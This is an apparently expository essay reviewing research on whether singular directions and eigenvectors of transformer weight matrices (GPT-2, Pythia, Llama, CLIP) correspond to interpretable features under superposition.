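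Millidge and Black hand-labelled the first 40 directions of all 24 MLP input matrices in GPT-2 medium, 960 in total, in about six hours. They accepted a direction only if roughly 70–80% of its tokens fitted one theme, and rejected most doubtful cases. Their main estimate was that about 70–80% of the top 50 directions in the later layers were highly interpretable.

They also found that the first singular direction usually had no theme, with the most common tokens at one end and the rarest at the other. Most directions in the early layers, up to about layer 5, were unreadable. Within each matrix, later directions were harder to read, and by about the hundredth most had no theme. An MLP input matrix in this model has 1,024 directions, so at most about a tenth of them are readable.

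Hand labelling took six hours for 960 directions, which is too slow for larger models, so Millidge and Black also had GPT-3 label the first 30 directions of the MLP matrices in GPT-2 small, medium and large, and used a second prompt to check each label. About 70–80% of the directions again passed, but the rate stayed roughly level across the 30 directions, whereas the rate from hand labelling rose and then fell. Millidge and Black called this a major inconsistency. They warned that GPT-3 tended to give meanings to lists that had none, and that the second prompt corrected this only partly.

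The method found no themes in a control test on matrices of random numbers. So the themes must come from something GPT-2 learned, not just from a human tendency to see patterns in lists of words.

*Traveling Words* (2023) later repeated the analysis on attention heads, looking at both the reading and the writing directions. It reports no interpretable heads in layer 0 and only one in layer 5, which concerned politics and chemistry. In layer 11, all but three heads were interpretable, including one whose directions mostly related to jobs and industries.

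The poor results in early layers may be partly due to the use of word lists. Reading a direction from its word list assumes that the direction affects the output directly, but later layers can transform what an early layer writes. Manvi and Tajreen tested this assumption in Gemma-2-2B by adding directions from their blocks of the weights to the stream. They compared the actual change in next-token scores with the change predicted from the word list. For MLP directions, the rank correlation was between about −0.03 and 0.07 in the first six layers, but about 0.91 in the last. These values are rough because each test used at most eight short texts. Still, a list of unrelated words in an early layer is weak evidence that the direction is meaningless.

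### Features or averages?

The readable directions might be features that the model uses, or each might be an average over a cluster of related features, as Millidge and Black allowed. The word lists hardly distinguish between these possibilities, because the average of ten instrument features would also have a list full of instruments. A person would label it "musical instruments" and count it as interpretable.

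The control with random matrices doesn't distinguish between the two explanations either, because both predict themes in trained weights and none in random ones. A better control would randomly rotate the top 50 singular directions of a trained matrix within the space they span. If the rotated directions had equally clear themes, the singular directions would have no special status in that space.

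Some details of the results fit averaging fairly well. Millidge and Black observed that the two ends of a direction typically concerned different aspects of one broad topic, such as "hearing" and "listening", as we would expect if the direction were the difference between two overlapping features. They also acknowledged in the post that the directions they rejected as mixed are evidence against every singular direction being a feature. But some of the readable directions may be features, if those features are strong and nearly at right angles to the rest.

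Deleting a direction shows whether the model uses it, which a word list can't show. When Millidge and Black removed a "fire" direction from one head, the model gave "fire" a much lower probability on a prompt that called for the word. Removing other directions from that head had less effect, and removing one for "ice" raised the probability. But deleting a direction that is an average of a cluster of features would also affect every feature in the cluster. In the example with ten instruments, it would remove 55% of each feature's squared length. The test can therefore rule out directions that the model ignores, but it can't rule out that a direction is an average of several features.

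One commenter worried that some of the directions might also be arbitrary, because when two singular values are nearly equal, a little noise in the matrix will mix their directions, as in the pentagon. Millidge replied with a corrected plot in which the head's 64 singular values were reasonably well spaced, so he doubted that this was the main problem. A gap between singular values makes a direction stable, but a stable direction can still be an average of several features. The top direction for the ten instruments is an example, even though its singular value is more than three times the next one.

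The more recent *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (Cho, Yang and colleagues, 2026) has the same difficulty with a different kind of label. It examines the top three singular directions of each QK and OV matrix in Llama 3.2-1B, a small Meta model. A language model described each direction from texts that activated it, then used the description to predict which other texts would activate it. One head in layer 11 attends from words about festivals to words about holidays and seasonal events. Its OV matrix has one direction for Christmas and another for pumpkin spice and Halloween. Setting one singular value of its QK matrix to zero weakened the attention from "pumpkin" to an earlier "Halloween".

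A singular direction labelled "Festivals and seasonal events" could represent one feature or an average over features for particular holidays. Cho and colleagues note that automatic labelling gives plausible descriptions even for random directions, so a high score doesn't show that a direction is worth interpreting. Many of their singular directions scored zero. They also accept that a singular direction may mix several meanings and that one feature may be spread over several singular directions.

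### Overlap with the variance of activations

The sum that singular directions maximise depends only on the weights, so a feature the model almost never uses counts as much as a common one of the same strength. The main directions of variance also depend on the data, since they are the orthogonal directions along which a layer's inputs vary most over a body of text. *Small Singular Values Matter* (Staats, Thamm and Rosenow, 2024) compared them with the input singular directions of BERT, Pythia and Llama-8B, recording each singular direction's largest cosine with any main direction of variance.

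Staats and colleagues also needed to know which singular values resulted from training. They treated values as signs of learning if they fell outside the range expected for a matrix of independent random numbers, which is given by the Marchenko–Pastur law. For a random matrix four times as long as it is wide, the largest singular value is about three times the smallest.

The overlap was high mainly where the singular values fell outside the random range. In an MLP input matrix of BERT, it exceeded 0.5 for the outlying values at both ends, while unrelated directions in 768 dimensions would typically give about 0.12. The query, key and value matrices of Pythia and Llama also showed strong overlap at their largest singular values. The singular values of attention output matrices mostly stayed within the random range, and the overlap there was negligible. In Pythia, the overlap appeared within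 the first 1,000 training steps. This makes sense because gradient descent builds each update to a matrix from that matrix's inputs, so the weights should grow along directions in which the inputs vary.

This is good evidence that leading singular directions matter to the model, but weak evidence that they are features. If the strengths of the features vary independently, the main directions of variance are the singular directions of a matrix like F whose column lengths are set by how much each feature varies. They are therefore orthogonal, cannot outnumber the dimensions, and are just as likely to average several features together. The two sets of directions may match because both average the same features. A single feature that varied a lot would also produce a match, so the result fits both explanations. The match is also loose, with an overlap of only 0.5.

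Staats and colleagues also tested whether the remaining directions matter. They divided the singular values of each Pythia matrix into tenths by size, set one tenth to zero in all matrices of one type, and measured how much worse the model predicted text. Removing the largest tenth did the most damage. But in the MLP matrices, removing the smallest tenth did more damage than removing some of the middle tenths. They suggest that in matrices that aren't square, training can make a singular value small to reduce the effect of one direction relative to the others.

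The smallest singular values mattered even more after fine-tuning, which is further training on a particular task. When Staats and colleagues removed them from BERT before fine-tuning it to answer yes-or-no questions, its accuracy hardly changed, but it dropped sharply when they removed them after fine-tuning. If GPT-2 is similar, some of what it has learned is in the hundreds of directions in each MLP matrix that Millidge and Black found unreadable.

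## When do singular directions match features after all?

When a matrix handles many related features at similar strengths, its singular directions tend to be averages of those features. But some attention heads may attend from one token to another because of a single feature in each. The QK matrix of such a head needs only one strong pair of singular directions, which could lie along the two features. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (Franco, Loughridge and Crovella, 2026) makes the most careful case that this happens, using a toy model, proofs and indirect evidence from two language models.

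### A toy model with an attention head

Franco and colleagues added one attention head to the kind of toy network that Elhage and colleagues used to demonstrate superposition. Each feature is present in a token with probability p, at a random strength between 0 and 1, and the network is trained to recover the strengths from the token's vector.

A table of targets sets how much the attention score should rise when the attending token contains feature i and the attended token contains feature j. Most entries are zero, and the nonzero ones mark the feature pairs that the head has to detect. Training adjusts the feature directions and the QK matrix together to minimize the reconstruction error plus λ times the error in the attention pattern. Unlike in a language model, the true features are known, so one can directly measure how well they align with the singular directions.

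Without an attention head, 20 features in ten dimensions formed ten pairs of opposites, which is a tight frame. When the head had to detect one pair of features, its QK matrix had one large singular value. The corresponding singular direction for the attending token lined up with the first feature, and the one for the attended token lined up with the second. Both features no longer had opposites and were at right angles to all the others.

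Singular directions also matched features when the head had to detect many pairs. In a model with 100 features in 50 dimensions, the head had to detect 20 pairs, with target scores falling from 26 to 7. All 40 features in those pairs lined up with singular directions, in the order of their target scores.

Franco and colleagues then varied one setting at a time in a model with 20 features, ten dimensions and four pairs to detect. At the default settings, every feature had a mean alignment of at least 0.997 over five training runs.

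| Setting | Range with good alignment | Where alignment failed |
|---|---|---|
| Probability p of each feature | 1 to 0.074 (all 1.00) | two of the four pairs at 0.038, three of the four at 0.020 |
| Weight λ of the attention error | 0.25 to 4 (0.97 or more) | both extremes, 0.0625 and 16, with lowest values of 0.32 at one and 0.62 at the other |
| Head dimension | 10, 8 and 6 (all 1.00) | two of the four pairs at dimension 4 (0.24) |
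| Number of features | 10 to 30 (0.99 or more) | none |
| Tokens to choose from | 2 to 32 (0.94 or more) | none |

The failures at low p are the most worrying, because superposition works best when features are rare. The default p is 0.52, so a typical token contains about ten of the 20 features. Franco and colleagues attribute the failures to a lack of examples. At p = 0.038, with four tokens to choose from, a given pair occurs in only about 0.5% of cases, so the head gains little by detecting it. A language model trains on far more text, which might make up for the rarity, but the toy results don't show whether it does.

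Some of the failures may also be less serious than they look. The scores compare the strongest pair only with the first singular direction, the second strongest only with the second, and so on. At head dimension 4, the second and third pairs both scored 0.24. If those two singular directions had nearly swapped, each would align at about 0.97 with the other's feature.

### Why the singular directions line up

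Suppose that the head has to detect feature x in the attending token and feature y in the attended token, and nothing else. Let the columns of X be all the features that can occur in the attending token, and the columns of Y those that can occur in the attended token. For a QK matrix Ω, the table of scores for every pair of features is XᵀΩY. Ideally, this table would have a 1 for the pair (x, y) and zeros everywhere else. Multiplying it by X on the left and Yᵀ on the right gives

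Σ_X Ω Σ_Y = xyᵀ, where Σ_X = XXᵀ and Σ_Y = YYᵀ

If both Σ matrices are invertible, it follows that

Ω = (Σ_X⁻¹x)(Σ_Y⁻¹y)ᵀ

This is a column times a row, so Ω has rank 1. Its only singular directions lie along Σ_X⁻¹x and Σ_Y⁻¹y, which are the features multiplied by the inverse feature covariance.

When features outnumber dimensions, usually no matrix can produce the ideal table exactly, and the formula gives the matrix that comes closest in the least-squares sense. Franco and colleagues use a multiple of this matrix as the "teacher" that generates the target attention, then prove that training on the attention patterns recovers it. The error is lowest only if the head's attention matches the teacher's on every input, which requires their scores to agree up to a constant. The tokens vary in enough directions that only one matrix satisfies this. The proof shows only that training recovers the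 matrix, whose form comes from the choice of teacher.

Multiplying by the inverse covariance turns the singular direction away from competing features. Suppose a plane contains just two features, 60° apart. The best direction for detecting the first is perpendicular to the second, because the second then has no component along it. This direction is 30° from the one along which the model writes the first feature, a cosine similarity of 0.87.

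In a tight frame, the covariance is a multiple of the identity, so its inverse changes only the length of x, and the singular direction matches the feature exactly. The pentagon is a tight frame, so a head that has to detect only feature A would have a singular direction along A, even though all five features are in superposition.

Singular directions match random features in a large space almost as well. In the earlier example of 24,576 random features in 768 dimensions, the formula predicts an alignment of about 0.98 for a head that detects one pair. Superposition in the residual stream therefore doesn't prevent a match if the head detects only one feature on each side.

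Clusters make the match worse. In the earlier example of ten musical instruments, the direction for detecting one instrument must be at right angles to the other nine, and its alignment with that instrument is 0.74. But it still identifies that instrument rather than the average of all ten.

Franco and colleagues also prove that alignment holds approximately when the frame is nearly tight. They write Σ_X as a multiple of I + E_X, where I is the identity and E_X describes how unevenly the features fill the space, and do the same for Σ_Y. If neither E_X nor E_Y multiplies the length of any vector by more than 0.05, the theorem guarantees an alignment of at least 0.96. At 0.1, the guarantee falls to 0.62, and above about 0.11 the theorem gives no guarantee.

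Real models are far outside this range. Franco and colleagues estimated E_X for GPT-2 using features from a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to find features in a model's activations. Their estimates were between 10 and 55, depending on the layer. A value of 10 means that some direction has 11 times its even share of the features' squared length.

The theorem is very conservative, however. In a toy model with fixed features, Franco and colleagues made the features as uneven as GPT-2's and trained only the head. The average alignment stayed above 0.75 even near the top of GPT-2's range. That is far better than chance, although an alignment of 0.75 still leaves out 44% of the feature's squared length. Multiplying the singular directions by Σ_X, which undoes the inverse in the formula, improved the match considerably. But in a language model, this correction requires estimating Σ_X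 from activations, so singular directions lose their main advantage of needing no data.

### How features leave superposition

Features can closely match different singular directions of one head only if the features are nearly orthogonal to one another. In the toy model, training made them nearly orthogonal. The first singular direction aligned with its feature by about step 1,500, while the feature hardly changed. The second singular direction kept moving until about step 4,000, and then its feature abruptly shifted to align with it.

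Franco and colleagues suggest that the features move apart to reduce interference in the reconstruction. They prove this for a small case with two features on each side. The proof assumes that the first pair already matches the top singular directions, that the QK matrix is fixed, and that the loss penalizes overlap between the two attended features. If an arrangement with these two at right angles fits the attention target as well as any other, the best arrangement must have them at right angles. This result follows almost directly from the penalty, and with so few features, crowding doesn't prevent it.

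The attention head is probably another reason. Without a head, two features can point in opposite directions along the same line, because the ReLU removes readings with the wrong sign. The head has no such step when it calculates its scores. If the attending and attended tokens contained the opposites of the two features that the head has to detect, the two negative readings would multiply to give a positive score and so a false match. Putting each feature that the head detects at right angles to all the others prevents this.

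The toy results fit with the limit on singular directions because the features that match are no longer in superposition for that head, and there are no more of them than the head has dimensions. The other features become more crowded. In the model with 20 features, the remaining 18 share eight dimensions. In the larger model, if the 40 features that the head detects are all at right angles to one another, they take up 40 of the 50 dimensions and leave ten for the other 60 features.

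A model can keep one head's features from overlapping with any others, but it can't do this for hundreds of heads. GPT-2 small has 144 heads and a residual stream of 768 dimensions, or about five dimensions per head. If each head needed several features without overlap, the stream would soon run out of dimensions. But heads may share features, and a feature that one head detects may need to be orthogonal only to others that often occur with it. Franco and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only one head and that it is unclear how a real model would divide its singular directions among features.

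Even if the features are orthogonal, two pairs with the same target score would have the same singular value, which would leave their singular directions arbitrary, as in the pentagon. The toy experiments with several pairs avoided this problem because each pair had a different target score. In a real head, the singular directions might mix orthogonal features of similar importance.

### When a head needs more features than it has dimensions

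Franco and colleagues briefly tested what happens beyond the limit. In one set of runs, a head of dimension 5 had to detect between 5 and 10 pairs, in a model with 20 features and 10 dimensions. The pairs with the highest target scores each kept their own singular direction, while those with the lowest scores all shared the last one, which has the smallest singular value. The same happened when a head of dimension 10 had to detect between 10 and 20 pairs.

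Franco and colleagues correctly conclude that most singular directions still match features, but this can be true even when most features don't match a singular direction. If the head has five directions and ten pairs to detect, four pairs can have a direction each while the other six share the fifth.

The head can't distinguish between the pairs that share a direction. Suppose it should attend from "doctor" to "hospital" and from "pilot" to "aircraft", and both pairs share one singular direction on each side. It will then also attend from "doctor" to "aircraft". We would expect this interference from superposition, but here it affects only the least important pairs.

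A researcher who examined only the top few directions of such a head would get an accurate picture of its most important features and miss the rest. This is much better than the averages of the previous section. But the tests used at most twice as many features as the head has dimensions, with target scores that fell in a regular way. It is unclear whether a head of dimension 64 that reads thousands of features would behave similarly.

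### Attention in Pythia and GPT-2

In a real model, nobody has a list of the true features to compare with. Franco and colleagues therefore tested a prediction. The attention score between an attending token r and an attended token t is a sum over the singular directions of the QK matrix:

score = s₁(u₁·r)(v₁·t) + s₂(u₂·r)(v₂·t) + …

A term is large only if r has a large component along uₖ and t has one along the matching vₖ. If singular directions match features and the head attends because of only a few features, few terms should be large. Franco and colleagues call this sparse attention decomposition. Attention to a token depends on how its score compares with the other tokens' scores, so they first subtracted the average of those scores.

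They tested this on indirect object identification, a standard task. One prompt begins "Then, Simon and Andrew were working at the restaurant" and continues with Simon deciding to give a basketball to somebody. The model should complete it with "Andrew". Earlier research had identified 12 heads that take part in this task in Pythia-160M, a small open model with published training checkpoints.

At the start of training, the terms were spread over many singular directions. By the end, one to four of a head's 64 directions were typically enough to account for its attention. In GPT-2 small, a few directions were also enough for most heads over 128 prompts. In Pythia, the decomposition was less sparse for some heads than for others, perhaps because some heads use more features.

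A few large singular values could in principle produce the same sparsity, so Franco and colleagues also rotated each head's singular directions at random while keeping its singular values. The sparsity disappeared. In some heads, moreover, the largest terms came from some of the smallest singular values. This is further evidence that the particular directions matter, and it means that looking only at those with the largest singular values, as Millidge and Black mostly did, can miss important ones.

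The evidence that these directions are features is still indirect, because an average over a cluster of features could also produce a single large term. If a head attended to any person's name through one singular direction along the average of many name features, its attention would decompose just as neatly. The same would be true of a head whose singular directions lined up with a few directions along which the activations vary a lot, and Staats and colleagues found some overlap of that kind. Franco and colleagues accept that some singular directions may match directions that are merely overrepresented among features.

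The count of one to four directions could understate how many contribute. It is the smallest number of terms that add up to at least the total, so large negative terms don't increase it. Several of Pythia's heads have both positive and negative terms with magnitudes in the thousands, so a few positive terms could exceed the total while many others partly cancelled them. The test also covered only heads already linked to one task and, for Pythia, a single prompt.

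A more direct test would compare the singular directions with features from a sparse autoencoder. Franco and colleagues used such features to measure how uneven GPT-2's features are, but directly examining features in real models was outside the scope of their paper.

### A direction that carries a signal between heads

Another way to test a singular direction is to change it and see whether the model's behaviour changes as expected. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, did this for GPT-2 small on the same task. The model's duplicate-token heads detect that a name has occurred before. Inhibition heads read this signal and write a second signal to the residual stream that makes a later "mover" head attend less to the repeated name. The mover head then copies the other name to the output.

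Merullo and colleagues wanted to find these connections in the weights. One way is to multiply the matrices of an earlier and a later head and compare the size of the product with the sizes of the two matrices. A large product means that the later head reads from directions the earlier one writes to. For whole matrices, this score was so noisy that heads known to interact didn't reliably score higher than random ones. They therefore split the OV matrix of each inhibition head into its 64 singular terms and scored each term separately. One or two terms in each head stood out, and in one head the best term scored five standard deviations above the average.

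Deleting the best term from one inhibition head usually weakened the mover head's preference for the correct name by 7–14%, although it made little difference for one of the four heads. When Merullo and colleagues kept only the best term in each of the four heads, the preference fell from 0.7 to 0.3, where 1 would mean that all the attention went to the correct name and 0 that both names got equal attention. When they instead kept only the term with the largest singular value, it fell to 0.04. A single well-chosen direction per head therefore preserved nearly half of the effect, but that direction could not be identified by the size of its singular value.

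These directions also had a clear meaning. Merullo and colleagues replaced a head's output with a multiple of its best output direction, so the output no longer depended on the head's input. The sign of the multiple determined whether the mover head avoided the first or the second name in the sentence, whatever the names were. The two signs thus behaved like two opposite features that share one singular direction.

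The most convincing result comes from copying activations along singular directions between prompts that differ only slightly. This removed 97.5% of the model's preference for the correct name and made it choose the other name in 35% of cases. Earlier researchers had used gradients to find the best single direction for the same purpose. Their direction removed 111.5% of the preference, meaning that it reversed on average, and made the model choose the other name in 45.1% of cases. The singular directions, which were taken from the weights, came fairly close to the optimised one, which would be surprising if they were arbitrary mixtures of features.

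But even these directions had limited capacity. Merullo and colleagues gave the model a list of objects to buy, repeated all but one in a different order, and asked for the missing one. With more than two objects, moving along one inhibition direction could make the mover head attend to the first or last object, but not to each object in between. Moving through the three-dimensional space of the best directions from three terms worked better. Different regions of this space made the head attend to different list positions, but the regions became small and fragmented at around nine or ten objects. When Merullo and colleagues set the three directions according to the correct answer's position, accuracy rose from 64% to 86% for three objects. For eight objects, it rose to about 51%, roughly the unmodified model's accuracy with four.

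If we treat "fourth in the list" as a feature, it is a combination of these directions and doesn't match any one of them. The singular directions identify the signal itself when there are two names to choose between, but only the space that contains it when there are ten objects.

The result doesn't hold for every kind of connection. Merullo and colleagues found no dominant term in the connection they tested between a head that attends to the previous token and an induction head (which continues a pattern that has occurred before). In Pythia-160M, they found one inhibition head that worked mainly through a single term. They started with heads whose functions were already known, and heads with unusually narrow functions may be the most likely to have singular directions that match features.

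### How many directions a task needs

In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) extended the test to every attention head and MLP in GPT-2 small. They gave each singular direction a weight between 0 and 1 and trained these weights to preserve the model's predictions while using as few directions as possible. In the OV and MLP matrices, they gave directions with weight 0 an input from a slightly altered prompt with a different answer. In the QK matrices, they removed such directions.

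They repeated this for three tasks: indirect object identification, continuing a text with a number larger than an earlier one, and choosing the right pronoun for a name. The KL divergence in the table measures how far the predicted probabilities moved from the full model's, with 0 meaning no change. "Exact match" appears to be the share of prompts on which the answer matched the full model's.

| Task | Directions kept | KL divergence | Accuracy, full model | Accuracy, reduced model | Exact match |
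|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 8.7% | 0.21 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Greater than | 4.8% | 0.23 | – | – | 0.33 |
| Gender pronoun | 3.2% | 0.13 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.86 |

The loss was small on the pronoun task and larger on the indirect object task. On the number task, the two models agreed only a third of the time, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim of minimal impact. However, the models can disagree and both be correct, as long as both answers are larger than the first number.

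The remaining set is also larger than the percentages suggest. GPT-2 small has about 37,000 singular directions in these matrices, so if the percentages apply to all of them together, the indirect object task still uses about 3,200. The chosen directions did better than the method's baselines, which picked directions at random or by largest singular value. This shows that the choice of directions matters, but not that singular directions are better than some other set of axes. The random rotations that Franco and colleagues used would be a good control for that comparison.

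*Beyond Components* also examines one of the mover heads, in layer 9. Its first singular direction responds 20–25 times more strongly to the first token of a text than to later ones. The 7th gives positive values for people's names and negative ones for actions such as "went" and "gave". The 28th also responds strongly to names, often more so at their first mention. Since names score highly on both the 7th and the 28th, there could be two features, or one "name" feature spread over both directions, and we can't tell which from the tokens' activations alone.

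Ahmad, Joshi and Modi call the computations in such a head "superposed", meaning that several share the head while each uses its own orthogonal direction. This is closer to the rotated code described by Shi and colleagues, and is not superposition in the sense used by Elhage and colleagues. Ahmad, Joshi and Modi acknowledge that they have no formal justification for assuming that singular directions correspond to meaningful computations. The theorems of Franco and colleagues provide part of that justification for QK matrices, but not for the OV and MLP matrices that *Beyond Components* also splits.

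## Could another reading of the weights find the features without data?

Singular directions are orthogonal only because the singular value decomposition requires it. Without that requirement, we can write a matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices whose directions overlap, and we can use more of them than the matrix's rank. But there are infinitely many such sums, and we can't tell from the matrix alone which one to prefer.

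### One matrix, many sets of features

Suppose that a layer reads each of the five features of the pentagon and writes it back along the same direction. Each feature fᵢ contributes the part fᵢfᵢᵀ, and the five parts add up to 2.5 times the identity matrix I. Many other sets of features give exactly the same matrix:

| Features that the layer reads and writes | Strength of each part | Total |
|---|---|---|
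| 2, at right angles | 2.5 | 2.5 I |
| 3, spaced 120° apart | 5/3 | 2.5 I |
| 5, spaced 72° apart | 1 | 2.5 I |
| 100, spaced 3.6° apart | 0.05 | 2.5 I |

Rotating any of these sets by any angle gives another set that produces the same matrix. All these layers multiply every input by 2.5, so no method that uses only the matrix can identify which set the model uses. The columns are (2.5, 0) and (0, 2.5), which don't identify the set either.

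The same is true of other matrices. If W = AB, the columns of A are the directions written and the rows of B are the directions read. For any invertible matrix M of the right size, W also equals (AM)(M⁻¹B), which has different directions on both sides. Looking for the fewest rank-1 parts doesn't solve the problem, because the fewest possible is always the rank, and even then the decomposition isn't unique. *A concise proof of Kruskal's theorem on tensor decomposition* (2009) calls it well known that any matrix of rank 2 or more has several decompositions into rank-1 parts.

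One fair objection is that a layer that multiplies everything by 2.5 has no separate features of its own. Braun and colleagues similarly would count a layer's linear map on d dimensions as a single d-dimensional part, even though a sparse network trained to imitate the layer could divide its inputs ever more finely. On this view, the five features in this example belong to the activations, and looking for them in the weights is a mistake. That seems right to me here, but it also means that such weights can't provide a list of the model's features.

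A sample of activations could be enough to identify the features if only a few are active at a time. Without a sample, the missing information has to come from another source.

### Parts that can only add up

Non-negative matrix factorisation allows no negative numbers in any part, so parts can't cancel one another. This can greatly reduce the number of possible answers. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 1, 0, 0), (1, 0, 1, 0), (0, 1, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 1, 1) has rank 3, because the first and last rows have the same sum as the middle two. But a non-negative part can cover at most two of the eight ones, so the matrix needs at least four parts. There are exactly two ways to choose four, either one part per row or one per column.

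So this method can use more parts than the matrix's rank, although Braun and colleagues state that it can't. They are right about matrices of full rank, including the one in their toy model, because one part per row or per column is always enough. An MLP matrix in a language model normally has full rank, so non-negativity doesn't require more parts than the rank there.

Requiring the directions to be non-negative can give a unique but wrong answer. Factorising 2.5 I this way always gives the two coordinate axes, whatever features the model uses. The answer also depends on the choice of axes, which is arbitrary in the residual stream. This rules out using the method on attention heads, whose matrices have low rank but read from and write to the stream. Non-negativity is a more natural assumption for image classifiers, many of which have neurons whose values are never negative. Braun and colleagues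 cite two papers from 2021 that factorised the weights of such models.

### Describing directions with a list of concepts

Another option is to take the candidate directions from outside the matrix. CLIP, a model first developed by OpenAI, has an image encoder and a text encoder that map pictures and phrases into the same space, so a picture of a dog lands near the word "dog". In *From Weights to Concepts* (2026), Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues used this space to describe the singular directions of the image encoder's attention heads. Their main test used an open version of CLIP with 24 layers of 16 heads each and concentrated on the last four layers, which have 4,096 output singular directions.

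They split each head's OV matrix with the singular value decomposition and map every output direction into the shared space. The candidates are 1.35 million words and phrases from ConceptNet, a public database. The algorithm then builds a description one concept at a time:

1. Choose the concept whose vector is most similar to the singular direction.
2. Find the non-negative weights with which the chosen concepts best reproduce the direction, and subtract the result.
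3. Choose the next concept by its similarity to what is left, plus a bonus for being similar to the concepts already chosen.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the description has the desired length, usually five concepts.

Without the bonus, the concepts reproduce the direction better but form a less coherent list.

For the top output direction of one head in the last layer, the list includes "pink red", "red telephone" and "scarlet reds". Other directions in the same head concern purple, blue and orange. Some directions mix topics. In a head mostly about materials, one direction is labelled "steel + drink", and its list includes both "stainless iron" and "comforting drink".

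The descriptions give some information about what the directions do. Gentile and colleagues tested this on pictures of birds against the wrong backgrounds, such as a water bird on land. They had a language model pick the directions whose descriptions concerned backgrounds or locations, and then they set the singular values of those directions to zero.

| Change to the model | Accuracy, all pictures | Accuracy, worst group |
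|---|---|---|
| None | 73.5% | 47.9% |
| Same number of random directions removed | 72.0% | 45.1% |
| Whole heads removed, chosen from activations | 81.8% | 68.0% |
| Background directions removed | 82.7% | 70.6% |

Other edits had much less effect. Strengthening directions relevant to a task improved accuracy by at most one percentage point on three image datasets. Suppressing directions linked to unsafe content only slightly raised the share of unsafe queries for which the model returned safe results, from 29.3% to 29.5% for text queries and from 38.9% to 40.4% for image queries.

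The algorithm only describes directions that the singular value decomposition has already chosen. With five concepts for each of a head's 64 output directions, it could list 320 overlapping concepts, far more than the rank. But these descriptions, like GPT-2's word lists, can't show whether a direction is a single feature or an average of several, particularly since the bonus favours related concepts.

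The description of a direction also depends on the list of concepts used. In the plane of the pentagon, the direction at 36° can be written as 0.62 of feature A plus 0.62 of feature B, as 0.81 of one coordinate axis plus 0.59 of the other, or as 1.15 and 0.68 of two features spaced 120° apart. All three descriptions fit perfectly, so a good fit doesn't show that the model uses the concepts on the list. Gentile and colleagues found that ConceptNet reproduced the directions better than three smaller lists, but we would expect a larger list to fit better whether or not its entries were features.

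Even 50 concepts did not fully reproduce every direction. Gentile and colleagues suggest that the remainder is noise or has no meaning that words can express. Some of it could also be features that ConceptNet has no phrase for. The remainder seems to matter little for the tasks they tried, because replacing the last layer's singular directions with their reconstructions hardly changed classification accuracy.

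The method is called data-free, but it is not entirely so. CLIP's image and text vectors cluster in different regions, and the method corrects for this with an average over a dataset of images. It also has to run every concept through the text encoder. A language model has no second encoder that maps phrases into the space of its activations, so the method would need another source of concept vectors to work on one.

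### Layers that multiply two readings

The layer's nonlinearity can provide information that a single matrix lacks. In a bilinear layer, each neuron takes two linear readings of the input and multiplies them. If neuron a reads along wₐ and vₐ and writes along pₐ, then

output = the sum, over every neuron a, of (wₐ·x)(vₐ·x)pₐ

The weights then form a three-way array, a block of numbers with one entry for every output coordinate and pair of input coordinates.

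To see why this helps, take two features f and g that are 60° apart. The singular directions of the matrix ffᵀ + ggᵀ are their sum and difference, which match neither feature. Now suppose that a bilinear layer squares its reading of each feature and writes the result along that feature. The amount that it writes along an output direction u is

(f·u)(f·x)² + (g·u)(g·x)²

If u is at right angles to g, the second term disappears and only f remains, and if u is at right angles to f, only g remains. For every other u, both terms are present. We can therefore find f and g, even though they overlap, by searching for the output directions that leave a single squared term. This doesn't work for a plain matrix, which has no third side to vary.

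Kruskal's theorem, from 1977, extends this to larger sets. *Border rank=rank for Kruskal tensors and a Kruskal's theorem for skew decompositions* (2026) gives a clean statement of it. Suppose that a three-way array is a sum of r parts, each made from one vector per side. Define the Kruskal rank of the vectors on a side as the largest k for which every k of them are linearly independent. If the three sides have Kruskal ranks k₁, k₂ and k₃, the decomposition is unique whenever

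2r ≤ k₁ + k₂ + k₃ − 2

In d dimensions each Kruskal rank is at most d, so r can be as high as 1.5d − 1, the figure *Kruskal's theorem* (2009) gives. For 768 dimensions this is 1,151 parts, and they need not be orthogonal. This exceeds the limit on singular directions, but it would cover less than 5% of the 24,576 features in the earlier example. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so decompositions with more parts may also be unique.

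However, we already know one decomposition of the array, in which each neuron is a part. If the neurons met Kruskal's condition, this would be the only decomposition, and we would learn nothing that we couldn't already read off the weights. A typical bilinear layer with a 512-dimensional input has 2,048 neurons, while the theorem covers at most 767 parts. We would learn something new only if the same array could be written with 767 parts or fewer.

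The decomposition is also not unique when two parts write along the same direction. Different pairs of squared readings can then produce the same output, just as a matrix of rank 2 has many decompositions. This is a serious restriction if a model computes one output feature from several input features.

### Eigenvectors for one output at a time

Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2025), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, use the three-way array differently. They choose an output direction u and combine the array along it, which leaves an ordinary matrix of interactions between input coordinates. Swapping the two readings makes no difference to the output, so they can make this matrix symmetric and split it into eigenvectors. The amount written along u is then

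λ₁(v₁·x)² + λ₂(v₂·x)² + …

where each vₖ is an eigenvector and λₖ, which may be negative, is its eigenvalue.

The eigenvectors for any one output direction are orthogonal and number at most d, so they have the same limit as singular directions. But eigenvectors for different outputs can overlap, so together they can far outnumber the dimensions. This resembles pooling singular directions across matrices, except that all the directions come from a single layer.

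Pearce and colleagues first tried this on small models that classify handwritten digits. Each digit had 512 eigenvectors, but only a few had non-negligible eigenvalues, and the leading ones resembled strokes or whole digits. The top eigenvectors from different training runs had cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9. They also trained a model to classify whether an image resembled a particular target or its negative. One eigenvector dominated, and it computed exactly that similarity. These results are encouraging, although image models this small may not need much superposition.

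One output feature in a six-layer language model trained on children's stories is active on negations such as "not" and makes positive words such as "good" more likely to follow. Its two main eigenvalues are 0.62 and −0.66. Input features for negation and for negative sentiment each have little effect on it alone but a strong effect together. This requires each input feature to have components of roughly equal size along both eigenvectors, so its alignment with either is at most about 0.71. The eigenvectors therefore match neither kind of feature.

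A further assumption can help here. If we treat the two eigenvalues as equal in size and assume that the output is a product of two readings, then

(v₁·x)² − (v₂·x)² = ((v₁ + v₂)·x)((v₁ − v₂)·x)

so the two readings lie along v₁ + v₂ and v₁ − v₂. These would be general directions for negation and negative sentiment. They still wouldn't separate the several input features of each kind that Pearce and colleagues found.

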